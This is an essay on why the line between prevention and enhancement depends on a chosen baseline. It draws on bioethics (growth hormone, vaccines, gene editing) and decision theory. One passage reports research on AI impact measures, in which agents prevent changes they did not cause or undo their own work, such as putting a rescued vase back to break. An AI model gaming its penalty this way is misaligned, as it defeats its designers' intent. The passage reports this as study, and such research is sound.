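# Why the line between prevention and enhancement depends on a baseline, and why objectives that rank outcomes lose it

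## The claim and the ideas it needs

Doctors, insurers and lawmakers often separate interventions that repair or protect a person's health from enhancements, which improve someone who is already well. A health service usually owes its patients the first kind but not enhancements. *Human Enhancement* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015, revised 2025) describes this boundary as the upper limit of professional and social duties. Under that limit, patients have no right to demand an enhancement from a doctor, and a fair insurance plan may exclude enhancements.

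The boundary does not sort techniques. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for a cyclist with an ankle injury and enhancement for a healthy cyclist who wants a competitive edge. The difference lies in the state against which one compares the result. That state is the baseline, or reference point, and the claim of this report concerns what happens to it when a person, an institution or a computer program chooses by ranking results. It has three parts:

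1. Whether an intervention restores, prevents or enhances depends on a baseline. A different baseline can change the label while the intervention and its result stay the same.
2. An objective that scores only end states gives the same score to any two routes that reach the same state. It makes no difference to the score whether a person arrived there through repair, protection or improvement.
3. A designer can build a baseline into the objective, at a price. Someone has to choose the baseline, and most choices require a model of events that never took place.

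One can accept all three and still doubt that the line between prevention and enhancement deserves any moral weight.

### Restoration, prevention and enhancement

Restoration brings someone who is below the baseline back up to it. Prevention keeps someone from falling below the baseline. Enhancement raises someone above it. All three definitions refer to a baseline, but none specifies where it is.

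A single intervention can do more than one of these things. Douglas (2013), in *Enhancement, Biomedical*, gives the example of the runner Oscar Pistorius, an amputee whose prosthetic legs restored his ability to run and arguably let him run faster than before. Based only on his starting condition, the legs would count as therapy. Douglas takes such cases as a reason to consider the end point as well, or even instead. On the definitions used here, the part of the gain up to the baseline is restoration, and the part beyond it is enhancement.

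The line between prevention and enhancement also depends on what one measures. A vaccine raises resistance to an infection above its ordinary level, so it looks like enhancement on a scale of immune function, even though it prevents a loss on a scale of health. Juengst (2021), in *"Prevention" and Human Gene Editing Governance*, reserves the term "preventive strengthening" for improving normal traits so that the body resists disease. He distinguishes this from "phenotypic prevention", which averts the effects of a harmful gene variant in a particular patient at risk. The worked example below uses one scale throughout to avoid this complication.

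### Three baselines

A norm baseline is whatever is normal for the species or for a reference group, such as people of the same age, regardless of the person's own history. A prior-state baseline is how things were earlier, usually for that same person. An inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Definitions of enhancement often mix two of these baselines. *Enhancement* (2017), a chapter in the National Academies' report on human genome editing, describes enhancement as commonly understood to mean a change to what is "normal", either for humans as a whole or for the individual before the change. The first is a norm baseline and the second is a prior-state baseline, and they can give opposite answers about the same patient. This problem is separate from the long dispute over what "normal" means.

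Philosophers who ask what it is to harm someone have ended up with a similar set of comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* distinguishes three notions of harm:

- On the diachronic notion, an act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she was before.
- On the subjunctive-historical notion, it harms her only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been had the agent not interacted with her at all.
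- On the threshold notion, it harms her only if it leaves her below some morally defined level.

The first two notions closely match the prior-state and inaction baselines. The threshold notion matches the norm baseline less closely, because a moral minimum need not be what is statistically or biologically normal. It also uses the inaction comparison, since a low state is a harm under this notion only if the person would have avoided that state without the agent.

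The notions differ on whether stealing from a wealthy person harms him. Suppose a thief takes a wealthy man's new convertible. The owner remains far above any plausible threshold, so on the threshold notion he has not been harmed. But he is plainly worse off than he would have been without the theft.

The prior-state and inaction baselines are the same unless something would change even if the agent did nothing. This is usually the case in medicine, where diseases progress and injuries heal on their own.

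### Four people and one device

Suppose a test scores hearing from 0 to 100, and 70 is normal. A device adds 30 points to whatever its wearer would have scored without it. Four people could use it.

Ana has scored 40 since birth and would reach 70 with the device. Ben has always scored 70 and would reach 100. Cara scores 70 now, but a disease will bring her down to 40 unless someone treats her. The device would keep her at 70. Dan once scored 100, lost 30 points in an accident, and would return to 100.

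| Person | Earlier score | Without the device | With the device | Norm baseline | Prior-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 40 | 70 | restoration | enhancement | benefit of 30 |
| Ben | 70 | 70 | 100 | enhancement | enhancement | benefit of 30 |
| Cara | 70 | 40 | 70 | prevention | prevention | benefit of 30 |
| Dan | 100 | 70 | 100 | enhancement | restoration | benefit of 30 |

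Under the norm baseline, the device repairs or protects Ana and Cara and enhances Ben and Dan. Under the prior-state baseline, it protects or repairs Cara and Dan and enhances Ana and Ben. The two baselines therefore give the same result for Ben and Cara and differ only on Ana and Dan.

Dan's situation is a known difficulty for anyone who defines health by normal function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on enhancement notes that naturally gifted people may have no claim to treatment for an injury that only brings them down into the normal range. Douglas reports a parallel case in which two people have an IQ of 100, but one had an IQ of 150 before a serious head injury and the other has always been average. By convention, raising the first person's performance counts as therapy and raising the second person's counts as enhancement, because their prior states differ.

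Few people, however, would call it enhancement to give Ana normal hearing, although she has heard poorly since birth and would end up with better hearing than she ever had. In everyday speech, people apparently switch between the two baselines and use whichever one shows a shortfall. By that mixed standard, only Ben receives an enhancement.

A prior-state baseline also needs a date. The table compares Dan with himself before the accident. If we compare him instead with himself on the morning he first puts on the device, when he scores 70, he belongs in the enhancement column with Ben. Cara's label can change too. If she gets the device only after the disease has run its course, and we still compare her with herself in her healthy years, the device restores what she lost. In work on AI agents, the date is normally the moment someone switches the agent on, and researchers call the prior-state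 baseline the starting-state baseline.

### Why the inaction baseline draws a different line

The last column of the table shows a gain of 30 for all four people. Ana and Cara each gain 70 minus 40, and Ben and Dan each gain 100 minus 70. The calculation uses neither the person's history nor the norm.

The column contains no restoration or prevention because the inaction baseline is, by definition, where the person ends up if the agent does nothing. There is therefore no shortfall to repair and no fall below the baseline to prevent. An act can leave the person above the baseline, below it or level with it. Applying the definition of enhancement mechanically would make all four cases enhancement, including Cara's, and the word would no longer distinguish between them. "Benefit" is a better name for a result above this baseline, and "harm" for a result below it.

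This comparison underlies what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe it as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. The harm–benefit line separates these two results. It differs from the prevention–enhancement line, because an intervention can benefit a person and still count as enhancement.

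Suppose Cara receives a weaker device that leaves her at 50. She benefits by 10 points compared with inaction, but she is 20 points below both her earlier hearing and normal hearing. Suppose also that Ben has worn the full device for some years and scores 100, and then a clumsy repair permanently reduces him to 80. The repair harms him by 20 points, though he still hears better than normal and better than he did before he had the device.

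A rule against leaving anyone worse off than under inaction would therefore permit the device for all four people and give no reason to serve any one of them first. Putting Ana and Cara ahead of Ben and Dan requires the norm, and putting Cara and Dan ahead of Ana and Ben requires their histories, neither of which the inaction baseline provides by itself.

### Utility and outcome-ranking objectives

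Decision theory describes choice with two quantities. Utility is a number that measures how good or how preferred an outcome is. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, staying dry without it is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. The umbrella keeps the walker dry in either weather, so taking it has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Under expected utility theory, the walker should take the umbrella because that act has the higher expected utility.

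An outcome-ranking objective scores only the state that results. Richens and colleagues call such objectives "factual" because they depend on what outcome occurs, not why. Their examples include survival time in medicine and financial cost. In the hearing case, the simplest objective of this kind adds up everyone's scores. With no device, the total is 40 + 70 + 40 + 70, or 220. One device would raise the total to 250, or to an expected 235 if it worked only half the time, whoever got it.

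An objective can value some points more than others. If each point up to 70 counts double and each point above 70 counts once, the device is worth 60 to Ana or Cara and 30 to Ben or Dan, so an optimizer with one device would give it to Ana or Cara. This matches the norm baseline's grouping, because a fixed norm is a point on the scale and the objective can change its weights there. But no scoring of hearing levels can reproduce the grouping by prior state. Ana and Cara have the same score as each other both without the device and with it, and so do Ben and Dan. Any objective that takes only those scores as input must therefore treat the members of each pair alike.

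Expected utility theory does not require so narrow a view of outcomes. In the theory, an outcome is something the chooser cares about for its own sake, so a chooser could list "Dan at 100, recovered from his accident" and "Ben at 100, improved" as separate outcomes with separate utilities. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. The second part of the claim is therefore about objectives whose outcomes leave out the history.

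### What a baseline costs

A designer who wants harm to count separately needs a counterfactual utility, which depends on both the outcome of the chosen act and what the alternatives would have produced. Richens and colleagues build one by subtracting a penalty for harm from ordinary utility. The penalty requires a causal model, which specifies how actions lead to results and so what would have happened to the same person under another action. Outcome statistics alone are not enough to determine this, because a clinic can record Cara's hearing with the device but not the hearing she would have had at that moment without it.

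The designer must also decide what counts as the alternative, and inaction is not always the natural choice. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a drug with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) include this choice in their definition as a default utility, under which an event can cause harm only when the outcome falls short of the default. They accept that people will disagree about the default. Suppose an automated system misses an operable brain tumour that a human reader would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have followed a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, so the death should be compared with the results possible under the policy of using it. The two sides can disagree about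 whether the patient was harmed even if they accept the same medical facts.

Baselines create a further problem for AI agents that act over many steps, because the agents may respond to the baseline in ways its designer did not intend. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies impact measures, which are penalties that lower an agent's reward when the world departs from a baseline. A starting-state baseline can give an agent a reason to stop changes it did not cause, such as a person eating a meal. An inaction baseline removes that reason but can lead the agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back afterwards, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing.

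## What medicine compares a patient with

Bioethicists were arguing about baselines, mostly the norm baseline, long before anyone built one into an AI agent. They disagree about what "normal" means, and even those who agree have trouble classifying prevention.

### Normal function

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the norm a definition that philosophers still dispute. He wanted to explain the medical principle that health is the absence of disease. The principle requires a very broad sense of "disease", one that takes in birth defects, broken bones and gunshot wounds. If injuries did not count, Boorse remarks, a person could be perfectly healthy and dead. His account has four parts:

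1. The reference class is a group of organisms with a uniform functional design. In practice this means an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine.
2. A normal function of a body part or process is its statistically typical contribution to the survival and reproduction of members of that class.
3. An organism is healthy when every part inside it is ready to do its normal work, whenever the usual occasion arises, at least as efficiently as is typical for the class.
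4. An internal state counts as a disease if it leaves any of these abilities below the typical level.

The lens of the human eye focuses light on the retina. This helps the great majority of people survive and reproduce, so focusing light is the lens's normal function. A cataract makes the lens less able to focus light than is typical, so it is a disease. A single lucky event does not create a function. If a squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so a car misses the squirrel, defence against cars is still not a function of squirrel tails.

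The words "at least" in the definition of health set a minimum but no maximum. Someone with better than typical hearing is healthy, and so is someone whose hearing drops from exceptional to typical. Dan's hearing score fell from 100 to 70 in an accident, but by that score alone he has no disease.

Boorse holds that all of this is a matter of fact, because whether a part contributes to survival and what is typical are both empirical questions. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse cannot defend this claim and that health involves value judgements. An obvious place for these is the choice of reference class. A boy who lacks growth hormone is normal among boys who lack growth hormone. Boorse can reply that such boys do not have a separate functional design, only a defective version of the usual one. The dispute is then about whether we can tell from biology alone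 which differences make a separate design and which make a defect.

### What a health service owes

Boorse describes disease without saying what anyone should do about it. The philosopher Norman Daniels used normal function to set a limit on what a health service must provide. In *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2000), he distinguishes services that prevent, cure or ease diseases and disabilities from interventions that improve a condition we regard as normal for our species, so prevention falls on the treatment side by definition.

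Daniels puts the line there because he sees health care as a way for a society to preserve equality of opportunity, as Juengst explains in *Enhancement Uses of Medical Technology*. Disease takes away some of the opportunities that a person's skills and talents would otherwise give her. Health care restores them by bringing her abilities back into the range typical of her age and sex. With James Sabin, Daniels turned this idea into a standard of "medical necessity" for deciding which services the public should pay for. Under that standard, a service that lifts someone above the typical range is an optional enhancement.

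The November 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on human enhancement adds a personal element to this approach. Doctors should return a patient to the typical range, and within that range to the level that was her "genetic birthright". Suppose the normal range for hearing runs from 60 to 80. A patient who drops from 78 to 62 would qualify for treatment even though 62 is normal, but a patient who has always scored 62 would not. The doctor can learn the range from physiology, but can learn where in it the patient belongs only from her history. The normal-function approach therefore contains something close to a prior-state baseline.

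Critics who write about disability object to the norm itself. The encyclopedia illustrates their point with the question of whether designers should make powered wheelchairs stop at the distance where a walker would tire, so that they do not enhance their users. Juengst's entry suggests that the line limits only what doctors must provide, so nobody has to restrict a wheelchair's range, though somebody may have to pay for the extra distance.

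What the encyclopedia calls professional domain accounts draw the line without a baseline, so they are an exception to the claim that the label depends on one. On these accounts, treatment is whatever the standards of the medical profession endorse, and enhancement is whatever the profession places outside its work. In Juengst's example, physiotherapy that a doctor prescribes to build muscle strength would be treatment, and weightlifting under a coach would be enhancement. But the encyclopedia points out that health professionals hold many competing views of what medicine is for and have often brought new problems under medicine's authority. Their conventions give them no principled reason to refuse further additions.

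### Two short boys

*Treating the Enhancement Debate* (Roberts, 2014) retells a case Daniels used to test his distinction. Two children both have a predicted adult height of 160 cm. One has growth hormone deficiency, and the other is short because his parents are short. On Daniels's distinction, only the child with the deficiency would get a prescription. Fox, writing in The New Atlantis, names the boys Nate and Carl and stresses that neither is responsible for his height, that both will face the same teasing, and that they have equally good reasons to want the hormone.

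Suppose that the hormone would add 8 cm to either boy's adult height. The labels depend on what we compare.

| Compared with | Boy with the deficiency | Boy with short parents |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hormone output for his age and sex | restoration | enhancement |
| Typical height of men in developed countries | restoration | restoration |
| The height his parents' heights would predict | restoration | enhancement |
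| His predicted height without the hormone | benefit of 8 cm | benefit of 8 cm |

Daniels bases his answer on hormone output. Roberts objects that 160 cm is abnormally short for a man in a developed country, so helping the second boy does not improve on a normal height. A defender of Daniels can reply, with Boorse, that functions belong to parts of the body, and that the second boy's pituitary gland, which releases the hormone, works normally. This reply is consistent, but it means that the doctor assesses the gland when the boy and his family care about his height.

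Comparing each boy with his parents also seems to support Daniels, because it indicates the height the deficient boy would have reached had his gland worked. But some deficiencies are inborn, and if this boy's own genes cause his, he never had the genetic prospect of growing taller than 160 cm, and it is hard to say what his genetic birthright was.

The diagnosis also involves choosing a norm. Calabria's *Growth Hormone Deficiency in Children* describes how doctors measure pituitary hormone levels and use MRI scans to look for structural abnormalities or, less often, a brain tumour. A tumour is either present or absent, but hormone levels vary by degrees, so someone has to set the level that counts as too low.

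Regulators and doctors have disagreed about the case. Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly (2007) reported that in 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for healthy children whose shortness has no defined cause. Paul Kaplowitz, a doctor at the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, said he told such children this was not an appropriate use of the hormone. The approval makes sense if the measure is height, whereas hormone output would support Kaplowitz's view.

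### Doing without the norm

The philosopher Julian Savulescu and his co-authors avoid the question of what is normal. Their welfarist account defines an enhancement as any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises her chances of leading a good life in her circumstances. Setting a broken leg is an enhancement by this definition, and so is giving growth hormone to either boy, if being taller would make his life go better.

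In *Disease Resistance and the Definition of Genetic Enhancement*, Kleiderman and colleagues (2017) describe a scale that runs from disease through health to enhanced function. Some writers count any move up this scale as an enhancement, even one from disease to health, while others count only a move that leaves someone "better than well". The welfarist account resembles the broader definition but measures well-being instead of health.

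Defining enhancement in terms of well-being makes it depend on what is good for the person, which not everyone accepts. Douglas notes that some philosophers would count a boost to a neutral or wholly bad capacity, such as the capacity for evil, as an enhancement. He thinks definitions that require some benefit may fit everyday speech better. Definitions that don't require one have the advantage of separating what an enhancement is from whether it is good.

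If the label "enhancement" depends on well-being, it also depends on circumstances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, faster reflexes might help a military pilot in combat but make a commercial airline pilot more prone to error. The same change could be an enhancement only for the military pilot, even if both began with identical reflexes.

Dropping the norm does not remove the need for a baseline, because a chance can only be higher than some other chance. For an embryo edited to resist infection, So and colleagues remark that neither of their two definitions of enhancement applies, since the edit keeps a healthy person from moving down the scale but does not move her up it. That is correct if we compare her with where she already is, but she may well end up higher than she would have been without the edit.

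Cara's hearing device raises the same issue, since it improves her hearing only compared with inaction. A welfarist who wants prevention to count as enhancement therefore has to use inaction as the baseline, and "enhancement" then means the same as "benefit". This is a merit of the account for anyone who thinks normality has no moral importance.

### The vaccine problem

A vaccine fits both categories in Daniels's distinction because it prevents a disease by improving a normal person's immune system. Roberts takes this as evidence against the distinction, since hardly anyone objects to vaccines and some governments require them.

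He adds a hypothetical treatment for people who live near Chernobyl, in radiation that a normal body cannot withstand for long. The treatment would raise their tolerance above the normal human level. The philosopher Michael Sandel sees the purpose of medicine as restoring and preserving the natural functions that make up health. The treatment would be medicine by Sandel's standard, because it preserves health, but an enhancement by Daniels's, because it improves a normal function.

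Boorse distinguishes being healthy from having something that helps one stay healthy. Lucrezia Borgia supposedly built up a tolerance for arsenic by taking small doses, and could then share a poisoned meal with her enemies. The tolerance left her healthier than them after the meal, but it did not make her healthier before it. Similarly, a person with a mutation that protects against colds will be healthy more often than others, but people without the mutation are not diseased. On this view, a vaccinated child is no healthier today than her unvaccinated neighbour, but she is more likely to be healthy next year. This explains why vaccination does not raise anyone above full health, but it does not settle how far doctors may raise a normal function to keep people healthy.

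Daniels's reply, as So and colleagues report it, is that vaccines make fuller use of our immune capabilities without extending them. This is plausible for an ordinary vaccine, which prepares a normal immune system to do something it can already do. It is less plausible for genetic changes. The CCR5-Δ32 variant lacks 32 DNA base pairs in the gene for a receptor on white blood cells, which prevents some strains of HIV from entering those cells. Someone whose genes are edited to include this variant is protected without making fuller use of an existing defence.

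So and colleagues nevertheless see no strong case for calling this edit an enhancement. They suggest that vaccination could be seen as a functional upgrade to the immune system, and the edit as only a change in a receptor's shape. The edit also appears to make people more susceptible to West Nile virus, so it may be more a trade-off than an improvement. Daniels's reply exempts vaccines from the enhancement label because they work through normal immunity, while this argument exempts the edit because it does not upgrade immunity at all. Someone who wants to exempt both needs both arguments, which have little in common.

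Another option is to give prevention its own category. *Ethical Issues in Enhancement* describes a scheme in which inoculating a child is one of five proper activities for a doctor but is not therapy, and enhancement begins only beyond the prevention of disease. So and colleagues answer that a third category helps only if the categories don't overlap. Douglas mentions the simpler fix of stipulating that an intervention is not an enhancement if its main purpose is to prevent disease or preserve normal function, but he admits that this is ad hoc.

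The most common response, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to ask what problem an intervention addresses. Treatment addresses the effects of diagnosable diseases and disabilities, while enhancement targets healthy traits. On this disease-based account, a genetic "vaccine" against predictable muscle damage would be acceptable even if it made muscles tougher than normal, but strengthening muscles that face no diagnosable risk would be enhancement. The account considers what would happen to the muscle without help as well as its present state, so it adds an inaction baseline to the norm. It also depends on a list of diseases, and the encyclopedia warns that people can easily invent new ones to justify an enhancement.

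### Juengst on prevention

The bioethicist Eric Juengst has worked on this problem for three decades. Juengst (1997), in *Can Enhancement Be Distinguished from Prevention in Genetic Medicine?*, considers genetic engineering that would strengthen immune function, make DNA repair more efficient or give cells extra receptors to process cholesterol. Each of these would prevent disease by improving something that already works normally. He concludes that one can still separate prevention from enhancement, but only by accepting two claims that he admits are old-fashioned:

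- Some health problems are best understood as entities, that is, as processes or parts within a biological system that are at least as real as the functions they inhibit.
- Legitimate preventive medicine should protect people from these pathological entities. It should not alter their bodies to help them escape social injustice.

Juengst's claim that diseases are entities departs from Boorse, who says that his account can do without them. For Boorse, complete freedom from disease is the same however one divides diseases into units, because it depends only on whether some function has fallen below the typical level. But prevention happens before any function has fallen, so a doctor who vaccinates a healthy child can point only to a threat. Juengst needs the disease to exist as a thing in its own right so that the doctor can say what the vaccine is for.

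The restriction on preventive medicine gives a reason to refuse growth hormone to the boy with short parents without measuring his height against a norm. He needs protection from other people's attitude to short men. In his encyclopedia entry, Juengst compares such treatment to blaming the victim, since it changes the child when the fault lies in his social surroundings. A critic could agree about where the fault lies and still doubt the line, because a boy may suffer as much from teasing as from an illness.

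Even if the line between prevention and enhancement is clear, a technique developed for one can be used for the other. Juengst, Henderson and colleagues (2018) argue that gene editing to prevent disease would incidentally make enhancement easier in several ways. They also warn that patients could lose the preventive benefits of the research if worries about enhancement led policymakers to penalise it. In a university press release, *Can scientists use gene editing for disease prevention but not human enhancement?* (2018), Juengst said that it would be easy to slide from one use to the other.

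Juengst (1995), in *"Prevention" and the goals of genetic medicine*, had already accused participants in the debate of confusing two senses of "prevention", phenotypic and genotypic. In 2021 he added a third, preventive strengthening. His definitions do not mention baselines, but each sense involves a different comparison.

Phenotypic prevention, which forestalls the effects of a harmful gene variant, requires an identifiable patient. We compare her health after the intervention with what she would otherwise have suffered. This comparison uses an inaction baseline for one person and a standard of health for what counts as a disease. Cara's case has the same form. Newborn screening is an established example, and Juengst thinks this kind of prevention has wide support because it helps a particular person whom doctors have a duty to help.

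Genotypic prevention stops parents from passing on a harmful variant to a child. There may be no patient. If a couple screen their embryos and choose one without the variant, they have not saved the resulting child from a disease, because without the screening a different child would have been born. The baseline therefore can't be that child's earlier state or what would have happened to her without the screening, and the comparison has to be between families or populations. Juengst notes that people call carrier screening for Tay-Sachs disease and beta-thalassaemia a success because fewer members of the communities concerned now have these conditions.

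Editing an embryo could belong under either heading. He Jiankui, the scientist behind the edited twins, defended his work as phenotypic prevention, with the embryos as his patients. Juengst replies that this defence depends on disputed claims about the identity and moral status of an early embryo. Someone who denies that the embryo is already the later patient has to compare families instead.

Preventive strengthening involves two comparisons. The trait rises above its norm, and the person avoids an illness she might otherwise have had. Juengst's example is a treatment that builds muscle in people with muscular dystrophy and that healthy people might want for social reasons. For the patients, the extra muscle offsets a loss that the disease has caused or will cause. A healthy user has no such loss, so only the rise above the norm remains.

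### Categories that overlap

The trouble in these examples seems to come from expecting each intervention to have a single label. The philosopher Alexandre Erler allows more than one. He calls vaccinations "preventive enhancements" and also recognises therapeutic enhancements, such as laser surgery that corrects short sight and leaves the patient with sharper vision than normal. Some interventions are purely treatment, prevention or enhancement, and others are mixtures.

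The categories can overlap and still be meaningful, just as a plant can be both edible and ornamental even though the two words mean different things. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia says that therapeutic and enhancing uses remain different even when they share a technology. It also reports, from work published in 2025, that techniques move from enhancement to therapy as well as the reverse. Researchers first developed and tested a form of brain stimulation on healthy people to see whether it made them more creative, and others later used it as therapy.

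The overlap between prevention and enhancement causes more difficulty for rules that depend on these categories than for the categories themselves. If a health service must fund prevention and may refuse enhancement, a preventive enhancement falls under both clauses, and somebody has to decide which description takes priority. According to the encyclopedia's current entry, the logical distinction between treatment and enhancement is clear, but how to use it and how much it matters morally remain in dispute. Its discussion of vaccines still raises the question of how researchers and doctors could be "drawing the line" at enhancement if this kind of prevention is acceptable.

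### A norm that moves

The discussion so far has treated the norm as fixed, but in Boorse's definition it changes with the reference class. This matters for ageing. Suppose Eva scored 70 on the hearing test at thirty. She is now eighty and scores 40, which is typical of women her age, and a treatment could bring her back to 70. This would be an enhancement compared with other women of eighty, but restoration compared with women of thirty or with herself at thirty. Without treatment she would stay at 40, so the benefit is 30 points. Her scores are the same as those of someone like Cara who goes untreated until her disease has run its course, yet by Boorse's standard Cara has a disease and Eva does not.

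Boorse divides a species by age because, for example, infants' skeletons grow and adults' do not, while adults produce sperm or eggs and infants do not. These examples justify separating children from adults, but they do less to justify separating the old from the young, because an old ear has the same function as a young one and performs it less well. Roberts considers a 90-year-old whose liver is failing. Giving her the liver function of a 20-year-old would take her far above what is natural at her age, but he thinks that once doctors are treating the liver anyway, it is arbitrary to forbid anything better than that natural level. Douglas notes that many people classify slowing normal ageing as enhancement, which makes sense only if they are comparing the patient with others of the same age.

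Norms also change from one period and place to another. Boorse regards species designs as almost constant except over evolutionary time, and for anatomy he is surely right: doctors can rely on a patient's having a pancreas. But how well and how long the parts typically work is less stable. Roberts points out that a normal lifespan in a rich country today is very different from one a century ago or one in the Democratic Republic of Congo today. If a treatment like Eva's became common, the typical score for women of eighty would rise. A woman who still scored 40 would then be below normal, and the same treatment would count as restoration for her, though it had been an enhancement for Eva.

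Medicine can cause this drift by trying to meet the norm. Roberts observes that if "normal" means the average, treating people below the average raises it and so creates a case for more treatment. Suppose five people score 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100, with an average of 70. Raising the lowest two to 70 brings the average to 78, which leaves three people below it. Raising those three to 78 brings the average to 82.8, and now four people are below it. Each later round closes a fifth of the gap between the average and the top score of 100. A policy of restoring everyone to the average therefore eventually brings everyone close to the best score.

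Defining normal as the most common score avoids this spiral. Roberts replies that it brings back the problem of the gifted person who loses an exceptional ability but still counts as normal. A health service could also stop the climb by fixing the norm at a chosen year's figures, but then it has to justify choosing that year over any other.

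## Whether the baseline carries moral weight

If the line between prevention and enhancement has no moral importance, an optimizer loses nothing by ignoring it. Philosophers disagree about whether the line matters morally, partly because they defend or attack different baselines. They also ask different questions, such as what a society owes a person, or what a stranger may do to her without her permission.

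### Fair opportunity

Norman Daniels wants health care to protect the opportunities that disease takes away. He bases this on the political philosopher John Rawls's principle that people with similar talents and similar willingness to use them should have similar prospects. On his view, society has a duty to correct only shortfalls from normal function, so in the hearing example it owes the device to Ana and Cara but not to Ben or Dan.

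One objection is that people do not choose their talents any more than their diseases. Luck egalitarians think justice should remove the effects of unchosen bad luck. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue that this view should support very strong forms of genetic enhancement, because a person who inherits little talent has been unlucky. Daniels's principle compares people with similar talents and so takes the distribution of talent as given. His defenders can reply that a health service needs a limit, and that a duty to correct every inequality of talent would have no obvious end. That is a good reason to limit a budget, but it does not show that the untalented have a weaker complaint than the sick.

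Dan might say that he has lost opportunities too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if gifted people can claim treatment that returns them to their own exceptional level, bringing everyone else up to that level should also count as health care. Only capacities that no human has ever had would still count as enhancements. Basing Dan's claim on his history, which Ben does not share, would avoid this result. But Ben and Dan both score 70 and have the same opportunities as far as hearing is concerned, so fair opportunity gives no reason to prefer Dan and supports only the norm baseline.

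### Harm, pure benefit and consent

Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) is about what one person may do to another without their consent. She imagines a rich man who wants to give gold to the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortably off, and he cannot contact them. He drops blocks of gold from a plane, taking care to miss people, but one block breaks a man's arm. Shiffrin thinks the injured man still has a complaint, even though he keeps the gold and may well be better off overall.

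She contrasts this with a rescue, in which someone may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from a worse injury. But nobody may break his arm to give him an exceptional memory or extra IQ points, even if he would gain on balance.

The inaction baseline cannot separate these cases. Suppose a broken arm lowers well-being by 10 units, and the rescue and the better memory each raise it by 50. Each man ends up 40 units better off than he would have been without intervention. Shiffrin therefore rejects the comparative view of harm. She defines harm as a bad condition, such as pain, injury or disability, and a "pure benefit" as a good that neither removes nor prevents such a condition. Of the three baselines, the norm comes closest to her view, although a bad condition need not be statistically unusual. If hearing at 40 is a bad condition and hearing at 70 is not, then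 on her view a doctor who cannot ask the patient may impose a lesser injury to fit the device to Ana or Cara, but not to Ben or Dan.

A critic might explain the contrast by uncertainty about what people want. Almost everyone would accept a broken arm to escape something worse, but people disagree about whether a better memory is worth a broken arm. An optimizer that estimated preferences well would then treat most of these cases as Shiffrin does, without drawing a line between harm and pure benefit. The two explanations give different answers when the doctor knows that the unconscious man would have welcomed the trade, and Shiffrin's verdict seems less secure in that case.

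Her view also has an awkward consequence for having children. Nobody can consent to being born, every life contains some harm, and a person who never exists is not in a bad condition. Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, argues that Shiffrin has in effect made a case against procreation as compelling as the philosopher David Benatar's better-known one, though she seems unwilling to conclude that procreation is always wrong. Anyone who thinks people may ordinarily have children has to weaken the asymmetry, perhaps by allowing a large enough pure benefit to justify some harm. Either way, Shiffrin's argument gives no reason to refuse Ben the device if he asks for it.

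### Keeping what already exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He objected to treating things as mere containers of value, to be discarded whenever another would hold more. Cohen was a Marxist, and he was not defending conservative politics.

Pugh and colleagues illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and could destroy it to make a more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should leave *David* alone because it matters as the particular thing it is, which Cohen calls particular value. Cohen also recognises personal value, which comes from a thing's relation to someone. For example, a woman may keep her wedding dress because she was married in it, and a finer dress would not replace it.

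Cohen applied both ideas to human nature. He would not want genetic engineering to remove all of our bad traits, envy included, partly because they are part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish. His argument uses a prior-state baseline, set at the present, and does not treat the norm as an ideal. As Pugh and colleagues point out, if human nature had been very different, the same argument would have supported preserving that nature instead.

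It is less clear how much the argument protects. *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber (Harry, 2007), quotes an early version of the essay in which Cohen declines to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. Cohen did say that justice always overrides it. Pugh and colleagues think that because he was also a luck egalitarian, his principles may require the genetic enhancements his conservatism seems to oppose.

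They also show that conserving a person's abilities can require enhancement, because normal ageing reduces hearing, memory and strength. If Eva, the eighty-year-old in the earlier example, had begun treatment at fifty, while she still heard well, Cohen's bias would have favoured it, even though it would count as enhancement by the norm for her age.

However, Cohen's argument only partly supports the prior-state baseline. The bias favours keeping value that exists, and Dan has already lost his exceptional hearing. Restoring it would not conserve existing value, so the argument does not directly give Dan priority over Ben.

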